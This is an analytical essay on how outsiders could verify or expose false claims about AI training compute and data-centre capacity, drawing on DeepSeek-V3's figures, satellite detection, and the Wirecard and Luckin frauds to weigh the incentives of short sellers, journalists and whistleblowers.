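In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the US, and many smaller ones could add up to a lot of capacity, so the rest isn't necessarily secret.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. It concludes that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s by its estimate. Such a site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

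The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source image classifier, as the paper acknowledges. In its test, the classifier found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had 3.2 megawatts. Four data centres are too few to establish the smallest size it can detect, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

An electricity company could spot a site that draws 10 megawatts day and night, but factories and cryptocurrency miners do that too. Sales records may be more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. They think outsiders couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

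Since 10,000 H100s can reach the EU's threshold in about a month, a developer could cross it at a site near the limit of what satellites can detect.

### A 100-megawatt example

Suppose an outsider has found a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, has good reason to think it contains H100s, and believes that a training run there lasted 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site has room for about 71,000 chips. If they all worked on the run at 40% utilisation, the total would be:

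71,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is more than twice California's threshold. But the outsider has no measurement of utilisation or of the share of the cluster that took part:

| Utilisation | Share of the cluster | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 100% | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50% | 100% | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The highest total is nearly seven times the lowest, and 10²⁶ lies between them. Allowing for Epoch AI's typical error in estimating power widens the range to 3 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁶. Even this may be too narrow, because Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of only 15–35% in its work on research spending at Chinese developers.

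Luckin's reported sales were 1.7 to 1.9 times what the observers' count implied, and the count had a sampling margin of about 7%. An outsider estimating training compute could not detect an exaggeration of that size. If a run used 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer reported 1.9 × 10²⁶, both figures would fit the evidence.

The comparison also makes the compute estimate look more reliable than it is. The observers at Luckin counted orders that customers collected, while an outsider looking at a data centre measures only its capacity. The equivalent at Luckin would have been to estimate sales from the number of coffee machines and the size of each shop's electricity connection, which would not have shown how many machines stood idle.

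An estimate of capacity is more useful for ruling claims out. A developer with 10 megawatts of H100s at one site would need about 324 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even if every chip ran at 50% utilisation. A claim to have done it in 90 days at that site alone would be false.

For the largest sites, this test no longer rules out much. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Amazon houses chips there for the AI developer Anthropic. Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, and Stargate Abilene is third at 824. With H100s and the same assumptions as before, a site the size of New Carlisle would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days.

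Epoch AI warns that its figures are for power capacity, not the power a site draws, and that one site may run many tasks for several users. Epoch often doesn't know who those users are. For example, it lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3's stated training time

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute without looking at any data centre if its developer publishes enough about the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published such details for its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one chip, and used 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips.

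The check relies on a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, a chip does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to improve it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only these active parameters count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is:

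6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. This main stage of training took 2.664 million of the stated GPU-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI compared this with an 8-bit maximum of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and got a utilisation of around 23%. Utilisation is about 35% against the H800's 16-bit speed, and neither figure is suspicious.

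The check could have exposed a very large understatement, but not a twofold error in either direction. Even at 100% utilisation, which nobody achieves, the work would have taken about 600,000 GPU-hours, so a claim of 500,000 could not have been true. But the true utilisation would have been about 11% if DeepSeek had reported half its real hours, and about 46% if it had reported twice its real hours. The first is poor and the second impressive, but both are possible.

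Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model for download, but the number of tokens comes only from DeepSeek. Someone inventing the GPU-hours could also have chosen a number of tokens to match, just as someone at Wirecard apparently supplied payment records that agreed with the partners' statements. The arithmetic therefore shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent without showing that they are true.

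Outsiders can also check the compute figure against V3's quality, which made some people doubt the figure. Llama 3 70B, an earlier Meta model, took about twice as much compute to train but did significantly worse on standard tests. Epoch AI attributes the difference to improvements in V3's design that Llama lacked. This explanation is plausible, and outsiders can study the design because DeepSeek published it, but it doesn't rule out extra training that DeepSeek didn't report.

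Satellite images would not have helped, because 2,048 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each need about 3 megawatts, far too little for a separate building to stand out reliably.

A threshold is hard to apply with the same arithmetic when a model falls close to it. In 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, multiplied LongCat's average of 48 billion active parameters by 35 trillion tokens and by six, and got 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the threshold in the EU's law. The true figure is probably a little higher, since the formula leaves out some of the work and Meituan said it had used "more than" 35 trillion tokens. But Cunningham calls the result only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

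Meituan didn't say how long the training run lasted or what utilisation it achieved, so Cunningham had to assume 30%, which Huawei had reported for a different model. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, didn't publish the number of training tokens for its Kimi K3 model, so he used LongCat's figure. If a developer reveals neither the parameter count nor the token count, outsiders can't do this check.

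### SemiAnalysis's dispute with the $6 million figure

DeepSeek priced its 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. Headlines rounded this to $6 million and often presented it as the cost of the model. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), called the figure "wrong" and said that using it this way was like quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product.

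SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer and used them for research and serving customers as well as training. SemiAnalysis put the servers' cost at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million.

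| What it measures | DeepSeek's figure | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used in V3's final training | 2,048 | No separate estimate |
| All Hopper chips available to DeepSeek | Not stated | About 50,000 |
| Rental value of V3's final training | $5.576 million | Accepted as a partial cost |
| Buying all the servers | Not stated | About $1.6 billion |
| Operating the servers | Not stated | $944 million |

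DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis can both be right. The 2,048 chips are 4% of 50,000. Running 50,000 chips for a year would provide 438 million GPU-hours, of which V3's final training would have used 0.6%. DeepSeek had also stated in its technical report that the cost left out earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues were mainly correcting how readers had interpreted the cost figure, although they were slightly wrong to say that it covered only pre-training, the main stage, because it also included about $250,000 for the later stages.

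Even the final run looks much more expensive if the chips are bought rather than rented. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply an average of $32,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, so 2,048 chips would cost about $66 million, nearly 12 times the rental value. The buyer could keep using the chips for years, so neither figure is the only correct cost of the run.

The estimate of 50,000 chips is harder to check than DeepSeek's GPU-hours. Patel and colleagues said they were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, but the detailed evidence is in a model that SemiAnalysis sells, so readers of the free article have to rely on the firm's reputation.

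### The market's reaction, and later evidence

Nvidia lost a record $600 billion or so in market value in one day in late January 2025. TechSpot attributed the fall to the belief that DeepSeek had trained its R1 model for a fraction of what its US rivals spent. If developers needed far fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. But the $5.576 million figure was the cost of V3, the model underlying R1, and the figure had been public for a month. R1's quality and the sudden publicity may have mattered as much as the cost.

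Unlike the false figure that Luckin's investors relied on, DeepSeek's figure was probably accurate for what it covered, but many people thought it covered much more. Even a perfect measurement of V3's training compute would have confirmed the figure without correcting their mistake.

ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reports that DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 on 512 H800s, in a paper in the journal Nature. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would be 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 12 days. R1 started from V3, so the costs of the two together come to about $5.9 million. The R1 figure also came from DeepSeek, and it doesn't show how many chips the company had.

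In July 2026, someone leaked a transcript of an investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. DeepSeek has confirmed neither the transcript nor the number, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. But the company paused a fundraising round after the leak, reportedly because Liang was frustrated that private discussions had become public. This makes the transcript more likely to be genuine.

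Liang's 20,000 may be consistent with SemiAnalysis's 50,000, because SemiAnalysis counted physical chips, including H20s, which are much slower than H100s at training. The 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s in its count alone come to 20,000 H-series equivalents. But Liang was speaking 16 months later, when DeepSeek should have had more chips. He also had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was asking investors for money.

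Later research supports SemiAnalysis's broader point that the final run is a small part of a model's cost. The title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives its main finding, and Cunningham thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's compute. If V3's final run took a fifth, the whole programme used about 14 million GPU-hours, worth $28 million at DeepSeek's rental price. That is five times the headline figure but less than 2% of $1.6 billion.

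### Which false claims could outsiders detect?

A claim about a large site that doesn't exist would be the easiest to expose. If a company announces that a 300-megawatt data centre is operating and satellite images show an empty field, no assumption about utilisation can make the claim true. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are detailed enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Satellite images can also show delays. Epoch AI noted, for example, that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site had paused.

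Outsiders could also catch a gross overstatement of a real site's power. If a company claims 300 megawatts and outsiders estimate 100 from the cooling equipment, the gap is much larger than Epoch AI's usual error, though someone should check for hidden cooling like Amazon's. If the company claimed 130 megawatts, the gap would be within that error. The date of the image also matters. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, so last year's picture could make an honest claim look like a large exaggeration.

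Even if the building is real, the owner may have filled the racks with dummy servers or installed fewer chips than the cooling allows. Shipment records would help, but a company might have moved the chips after they arrived.

Outsiders can detect a false claim about a training run only if it conflicts with what the hardware can do or with the developer's other figures. They could reject a claim that implied more than 100% utilisation, or more chips than the site could power. A developer that stayed within those limits could misstate its compute by a factor of two with little risk that outsiders would contradict it.

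An unreported training run inside a real cluster would be almost impossible to see from outside. Under the assumptions above, a developer using a tenth of a site the size of New Carlisle could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days while the other chips served customers. The building, permits and cooling equipment would look the same with or without the run. A thermal image or an electricity bill would show only that the chips were busy. Finding the run would require logs of what each chip was doing, or an employee willing to talk.

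## Who would gain from exposing a false compute claim?

Short sellers could profit from exposing a listed company that had overstated its computing capacity, because its share price would probably fall. They would rarely profit from exposing a developer that had understated its training compute, because any fine would be tiny compared with what the leading developers are worth. The biggest fine for a large developer in current law is 3% of a year's revenue. Employees and chip suppliers could prove either kind of falsehood more easily than outsiders, but many of them own shares in the developer and would lose money if the price fell.

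### The short seller's calculation

Before paying for an investigation, a short seller can estimate what it is worth to her:

expected gain = position × expected price fall × chance of being right and believed in time – costs

A short seller has to pay for research, borrowed shares and lawyers. In an invented example, she shorts $10 million of shares in a cloud company that she suspects of making up a data centre. She expects the price to fall by 60% if investors believe her, and she sees a 40% chance of that within a year, so her expected gain before costs is $2.4 million. Research costs $500,000, about what the Luckin count cost, borrowing the shares at 5% costs another $500,000, and she sets aside $300,000 for lawyers. That leaves an expected gain of $1.1 million.

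The formula leaves out what happens the other 60% of the time. If the price then rises by 20% before she gives up, she loses $2 million. A 60% chance of that loss costs her $1.2 million on average, which turns her expected profit into an expected loss of $100,000.

She can face those odds even if she is fairly sure of her facts. If she is 80% sure that the data centre doesn't exist, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that investors will accept this within the year, her chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

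### Shorting Wirecard in 2016 and in 2020

Wirecard's shares closed 2015 at €46.50, according to its *Annual Report 2016* (2020). Its *Annual Report 2018* (2020) gives the record close as €195.75. CMC Markets' *How an accounting scandal brought Wirecard’s share price to its knees* reports a price of €2.48 on 9 July 2020, down 97.8% for the year, which implies that the shares began 2020 at about €113. The table shows the gain or loss, before costs, on every €100 of shares sold short.

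| Date | Share price | Short opened at the start of 2016 | Short opened at the start of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low of 2016 | €29.40 | +€37 | |
| End of 2017 | €93.07 | –€100 | |
| 3 September 2018 | €195.75 | –€321 | |
| End of 2018 | €132.80 | –€186 | |
| High of January 2020 | about €140 | –€201 | –€24 |
| 17 June 2020 | €104.50 | –€125 | +€8 |
| 23 June 2020 | €17.16 | +€63 | +€85 |
| 9 July 2020 | €2.48 | +€95 | +€98 |

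The two bets ended only €3 apart, but the seller who started in 2016 first had to survive a loss of €321. If she had €200 of her own money for every €100 of shares she shorted, she would have run out at a share price of €139.50, which Wirecard passed during 2018. Her broker would have closed the trade by then, and she would have made nothing from the collapse two years later.

Borrowing shares for four and a half years is also expensive. At 2% a year on an average share price of about €100, the fees come to roughly €19 for every €100 of shares originally sold short. At 5% they come to €48, half the final gain. Accounts of the actual fees differ. Fahmi Quadir, whose fund Safkhet Capital started looking at Wirecard in late 2017, said in GlobalCapital's *‘What Wirecard put its critics through is heinous’* that she paid little or nothing to borrow the shares for much of the time. By 16 June 2020,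 two days before Wirecard disclosed the problem with its cash, the fee was 17.5%.

Some short sellers lost money on Wirecard despite being right. John Hempton's hedge fund, Bronte Capital, bet against the company for roughly a decade, starting when the shares cost about €8. GlobalCapital's *Hempton* reports that the bet became the fund's biggest loss, because the profit from the collapse didn't cover the earlier losses. Hempton told investors that the shares of some frauds go from 10 to 100 before falling to 0, and that the fund has to buy back shares as the price rises to limit its risk.

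Bronte survived because it rarely puts more than 0.6% of its money into a bet against one company. If the company's shares rose tenfold and the fund did nothing, a bet of that size would lose 5.4% of the fund's money, whereas a 10% bet would lose 90%. But small bets also limit how much a fund can sensibly spend on an investigation. Bronte managed about $600 million, so a 0.6% bet was worth $3.6 million. Even if the target's shares became worthless, a $500,000 count like the one at Luckin would use up about 14% of the profit.

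The Irish Times' *Short selling is not for those seeking a stress-free life* reports that Ennismore, a $500 million fund, made only about $10 million after six years of work on Wirecard, and would have lost money without some final bets placed after the missing cash became public. Those late bets required no investigation. Someone who shorted the shares at €17.16 on 23 June, the day after Wirecard's board conceded that the money probably didn't exist, made 86% by 9 July. A trader who waited until 26 June could have lost heavily, since the price rose 347% in the next four days.

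Safkhet did much better. Celarier (2020) reported in *Fahmi Quadir's Winning Wirecard Short* that it had more than a quarter of its capital in the bet in June 2020. Quadir says she traded around events that she expected to move the price. In early 2020 the obvious one was the report KPMG would have to make on its examination of the partner business. Nobody had ordered an investigation like that in 2016. A short seller who doubts a developer's training compute figure today is in the same position as those in 2016, because nobody has to check the figure by any set date.

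The authorities can add to the risks of exposing a false claim. Fraser Perring, who co-wrote the Zatarra dossier, sent BaFin his findings in February 2016. He told Focus Malaysia (*Germany's long, lonely campaign*) that he heard nothing until 2018, when he learned that he was under criminal investigation. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2020. Regulators can also restrict short selling. According to The Economist's *Shooting the messenger*, Wirecard's shares had fallen by more than 40% in under three weeks by the time BaFin banned new short positions in February 2019, and they then recovered.

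### Exposing overstated capacity

A false claim of extra capacity, like Luckin's false sales, makes a business look bigger than it is. A cloud company that claims to operate 300 megawatts but has only 100 can rent out only a third of the chips that investors expect. A short seller could prove this with satellite images and permits, and the share price should fall.

The effect on a developer's shares is harder to predict, because a developer mostly buys computing rather than selling it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its listing documents, as reported in IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* This was 55% of its revenue. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing through the end of the decade, and its investors have grown more worried about its finances, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan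 Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Some of those investors might be relieved that a developer had bought less computing than it claimed, but others would conclude that its models would fall behind. Suppliers' shares would be a simpler bet, because a missing order reduces their sales whatever investors think of the developer.

### Exposing understated training compute

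A developer might understate its training compute to stay below a compute threshold and avoid the legal duties that apply above it. The biggest developers have the least to gain from this, because they almost certainly have models above the thresholds already. A smaller developer has more to gain if its model is close to a threshold.

The maximum fines look very different when set against OpenAI's revenue, which the company expects to reach $35 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026):

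| Law | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (about $1.05 billion for OpenAI) | 11 days |
| California's frontier AI act | $1 million per violation | 15 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 15 to 45 minutes |

California's fines apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer just over the compute threshold wouldn't face even the $1 million fine.

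Anthropic makes a convenient example because its shares are listed, though nobody has accused it of understating its training compute. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports $17 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the largest possible EU fine about $1.5 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.6 trillion in December, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. The fine would be 0.09% of that value, or about 11 cents on a $121 share.

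A short seller with a $10 million position would make about $9,400 from a fall of that size. To pay for a $500,000 investigation, she would need to short more than $530 million of shares, even if she were certain of the result.

A halt in sales could cost a developer much more than a fine. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or order the provider to withdraw it. Suppose a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU and the Commission stopped those sales for three months. At the third quarter's rate, the company would lose $3.4 billion, more than twice the maximum fine. But regulators usually give a company a chance to correct its paperwork first, so a short seller could hardly count on a halt.

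The share price might also fall because investors stopped trusting the company's other figures. If managers had falsified logs to deceive the Commission, shareholders would wonder whether they had falsified the accounts too. An honest disagreement over which experiments to include in the compute total would probably concern only the regulator.

An outsider could occasionally profit from exposing an understated compute figure by first buying another company's shares. News about DeepSeek sent Nvidia's shares down in January 2025. Anyone who could prove that DeepSeek had used ten times as much compute as it reported could have bought Nvidia shares, published the evidence and waited for the price to recover. This works only when the false figure has already moved another company's share price.

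### Which developers can investors bet against?

Nobody can short a company whose shares they can't borrow, so a developer's ownership matters:

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Possible indirect bets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November | Amazon, Alphabet |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June | |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Meituan | Listed themselves or part of a listed company | Their chip suppliers |
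| OpenAI | Private; preparing to list in the first half of 2027 | SoftBank, Oracle, Nvidia |
| DeepSeek | Private | No close substitute |

Anthropic's listing gave short sellers their first chance to bet directly against a large company whose main business is developing AI models. To do so they must borrow shares, but only 7.4% of Anthropic's shares trade freely, according to *Anthropic-Rally kühlt rasch ab* (2026), an analysis by Violeta Todorova at the fund provider Leverage Shares. With so few in circulation, borrowing may be expensive and the price can jump. The shares briefly fell below the listing price of $83, then rose to 45% above it within weeks. A short seller who had found a false claim and shorted the stock at $83 would have lost 45% by then.

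OpenAI filed for a listing in June and originally planned to complete it in 2026. Until it does, one of the closest substitutes for shorting its shares is shorting SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owns part of it. SoftBank's shares fell in June on reports that OpenAI might postpone its listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). They fell again in December on news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. But SoftBank owns many other things, and good news about any of them could wipe out the short seller's gain.

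Amazon is a poor substitute for Anthropic for the same reason. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion at the listing price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If a scandal cut Anthropic's value by 20%, Amazon would lose about $32 billion, which is at most 3% of Amazon's own value of well over $1 trillion.

Going public makes a developer disclose more, but mostly about money. Anthropic's listing documents give computing costs of $8.95 billion for six months. At $2 per H100-hour, the price DeepSeek used for its own chips, that would pay for about 4.5 billion hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours would provide about 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 64 times California's threshold of 10²⁶. This estimate is very rough, because the costs include other infrastructure and answering customers' questions. Even so, a developer spending this much could leave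 out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP without its costs looking odd.

### What suppliers and rivals know

Chip makers know what they shipped, and cloud companies know what they rented out. Many also own shares in the developers they supply. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the company's listing. Amazon houses Anthropic's chips in Indiana and owns close to 11% of the company. A supplier that exposed an overstated figure would lose a customer's trust and reduce the value of its investment.

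Rival developers have better reason to look for errors, because they gain customers if a competitor loses its reputation. Their engineers also know how much compute a given model should take to train, and they can test the competitor's product. But a rival that publishes an accusation invites the same questions about its own training runs, and readers will discount what it says. It would probably prefer to pass its suspicions to a reporter.

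### Journalists and research institutes

The Wirecard investigation won the FT several prizes, including journalist of the year for McCrum, and led to a book and a documentary. Before that, the newspaper risked its reputation. McCrum recalls that Wirecard had turned the dispute into a fight in which either the company or the FT had to be wrong, and that for a long time the FT appeared to be wrong.

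Journalists may put less effort into investigating a false compute figure than missing cash. A report that a developer misstated the number of operations used in training by a factor of two would interest few readers and be expensive to prove. A story about invented data centres or a deceived regulator would interest many more.

Research institutes can work on the duller question because some of their funders care about it for its own sake. Epoch AI builds its reputation when its estimates turn out to be right. But institutes may depend on the companies they study. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have disclosed this sooner. An institute can also lose access to a developer's staff if it accuses the company of lying, and few institutes could pay legal bills like the FT's.

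### Employees and the rules that protect them

Employees have the best evidence of a false compute claim, but they often have the most to lose by exposing it. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, at least on paper. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $400,000 if her disclosure cut the share price by 20%, and she might also lose her job.

Former employees have sometimes risked their shares too. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and it could cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he expected to lose about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it, and he kept his shares.

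Several rules now protect people who report problems at AI companies, and lawmakers have proposed others:

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | Reward | Does it cover a false compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | In force since January 2026 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | None | Yes, if the figure hid a breach of the act |
| EU whistleblower directive | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors, shareholders | None | Yes, if the provider broke the AI Act |
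| SEC whistleblower programme | In force | Anyone with original information | 10–30% of penalties, if these exceed $1 million | Only if the figure misled investors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | None | Only if it broke federal law or involved a serious danger |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Introduced in the US Congress in April 2025 | People who report breaches of chip export rules | 10–30% of fines | No |

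California's new protection is for employees who work on critical safety incidents. The engineer who schedules training runs and the accountant who pays for the chips would know the true compute total, but they may not do that work. They would then have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. EU law also protects contractors, such as those who maintain the machines, but it may be of little use to someone whose employer is in San Francisco.

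The SEC's programme is the only one in force that could make an insider rich. If a developer paid the same $180 million penalty as Luckin for misleading investors about its capacity, the person who reported it could receive between $18 million and $54 million. A private company can also break securities law when it sells shares, so OpenAI's employees could qualify for an award before the company lists. But an engineer who proves that a developer gave regulators a false figure for a model that crossed a threshold gets no reward if no investor relied on that figure.

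### Publishing figures that outsiders can disprove

Outsiders could test Luckin's claims because the company had committed to a specific number, 444 items per shop per day. A statement that a training run used "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP" covers a tenfold range, and outsiders whose own estimates are uncertain by a factor of seven could rarely prove it wrong. To make a testable claim, a developer would have to give the number and type of chips, the hours they ran, the dates, and enough detail about the model to check the total, as DeepSeek did for V3.

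Developers object that these details are trade secrets. A competitor who knows how many parameters and tokens a model used can work out how efficiently the developer trains its models and roughly what it costs to run them. Total compute alone reveals much less, because a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much as a large model trained on less. But outsiders can't check the total without the details.

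The security objection is strongest for facts about a particular run. A thief or saboteur would like to know which machines hold an unreleased model and when its training will finish. The location and size of a large data centre are less secret, since satellites already show the building. Developers could address most of this concern by publishing these details a few months after a model's release. But investors and regulators may act on a false figure in the meantime, as investors did when Luckin sold them shares.

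Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of general-purpose models must record the operations and time used in training and give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request, rather than publish them. The office must protect trade secrets. This leaves the checking to officials who receive the numbers from the company itself, much as EY received documents from Wirecard.

### Paying insiders

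A reward could compensate employees for lost shares and careers. Employees expose a high share of healthcare frauds, which suggests that money does bring people forward. Lawmakers could extend the SEC's rewards, 10–30% of the fine, to breaches of AI law. California's maximum fine of $1 million would then pay an employee only $100,000 to $300,000, less than the $400,000 that the employee with $2 million in shares would lose. The largest EU fine on OpenAI would pay at least $105 million. A reward tied to fines would therefore work in Europe but do little in California unless the state also raised its penalties.

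Companies object that rewards encourage people to report weak suspicions, or to say nothing internally while the problem and the eventual fine grow. Paying only after a successful case discourages weak reports. Waiting is harder to prevent, but an agency can reduce the reward for someone who delayed without good reason.

### Protecting critics from lawsuits and investigations

Some laws let a court quickly dismiss a suit that a company brings mainly to silence criticism. California has had one for decades, and a 2024 EU directive requires similar protection in civil cases with a cross-border element. These rules could help a small research institute that received a threatening letter after publishing a careful estimate. They wouldn't have stopped the criminal investigations of Perring and the FT's reporters.

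Quadir warned BaFin in 2019 that its short-selling ban could deter whistleblowers by making them fear punishment for telling the truth. Legal protection for critics would also help people who bet on a fall and then publish falsehoods, so lawmakers could limit it to critics who disclose their financial interest and publish their method. It would then cover honest mistakes by those critics, but a seller who hid her position would have to defend herself without it.

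### Making regulators examine outside evidence

Matthew Earl, an early Wirecard short seller, argued in Bloomberg's *Wirecard Adds to Roster of Short Sellers’ Victories in Europe* (2020) that regulators should examine critics' allegations with an open mind instead of ignoring or persecuting the critics. One reason not to accept such allegations too readily, from the same article, is that Earl's own firm had criticised Eurofins, a laboratory company whose shares later rose to a record. But in December 2019 Muddy Waters accused the hospital operator NMC Health of understating its debt, and within months NMC had uncovered $2.7 billion of hidden debt.

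A regulator with a duty to examine evidence would have to reply by a deadline and say what it had checked, both before investigating the critic, but it would not have to agree with the evidence. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, authorities must already acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. For compute, the AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, who can alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk". The Commission can then demand records from the provider.

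Officials could reasonably object that rivals and short sellers would flood them with accusations. They could reject any accusation that doesn't include a calculation with stated assumptions. They could then start with a small check, requesting the chip-hours the developer recorded and, if the developer rents its machines, separately requesting the cloud company's invoices.
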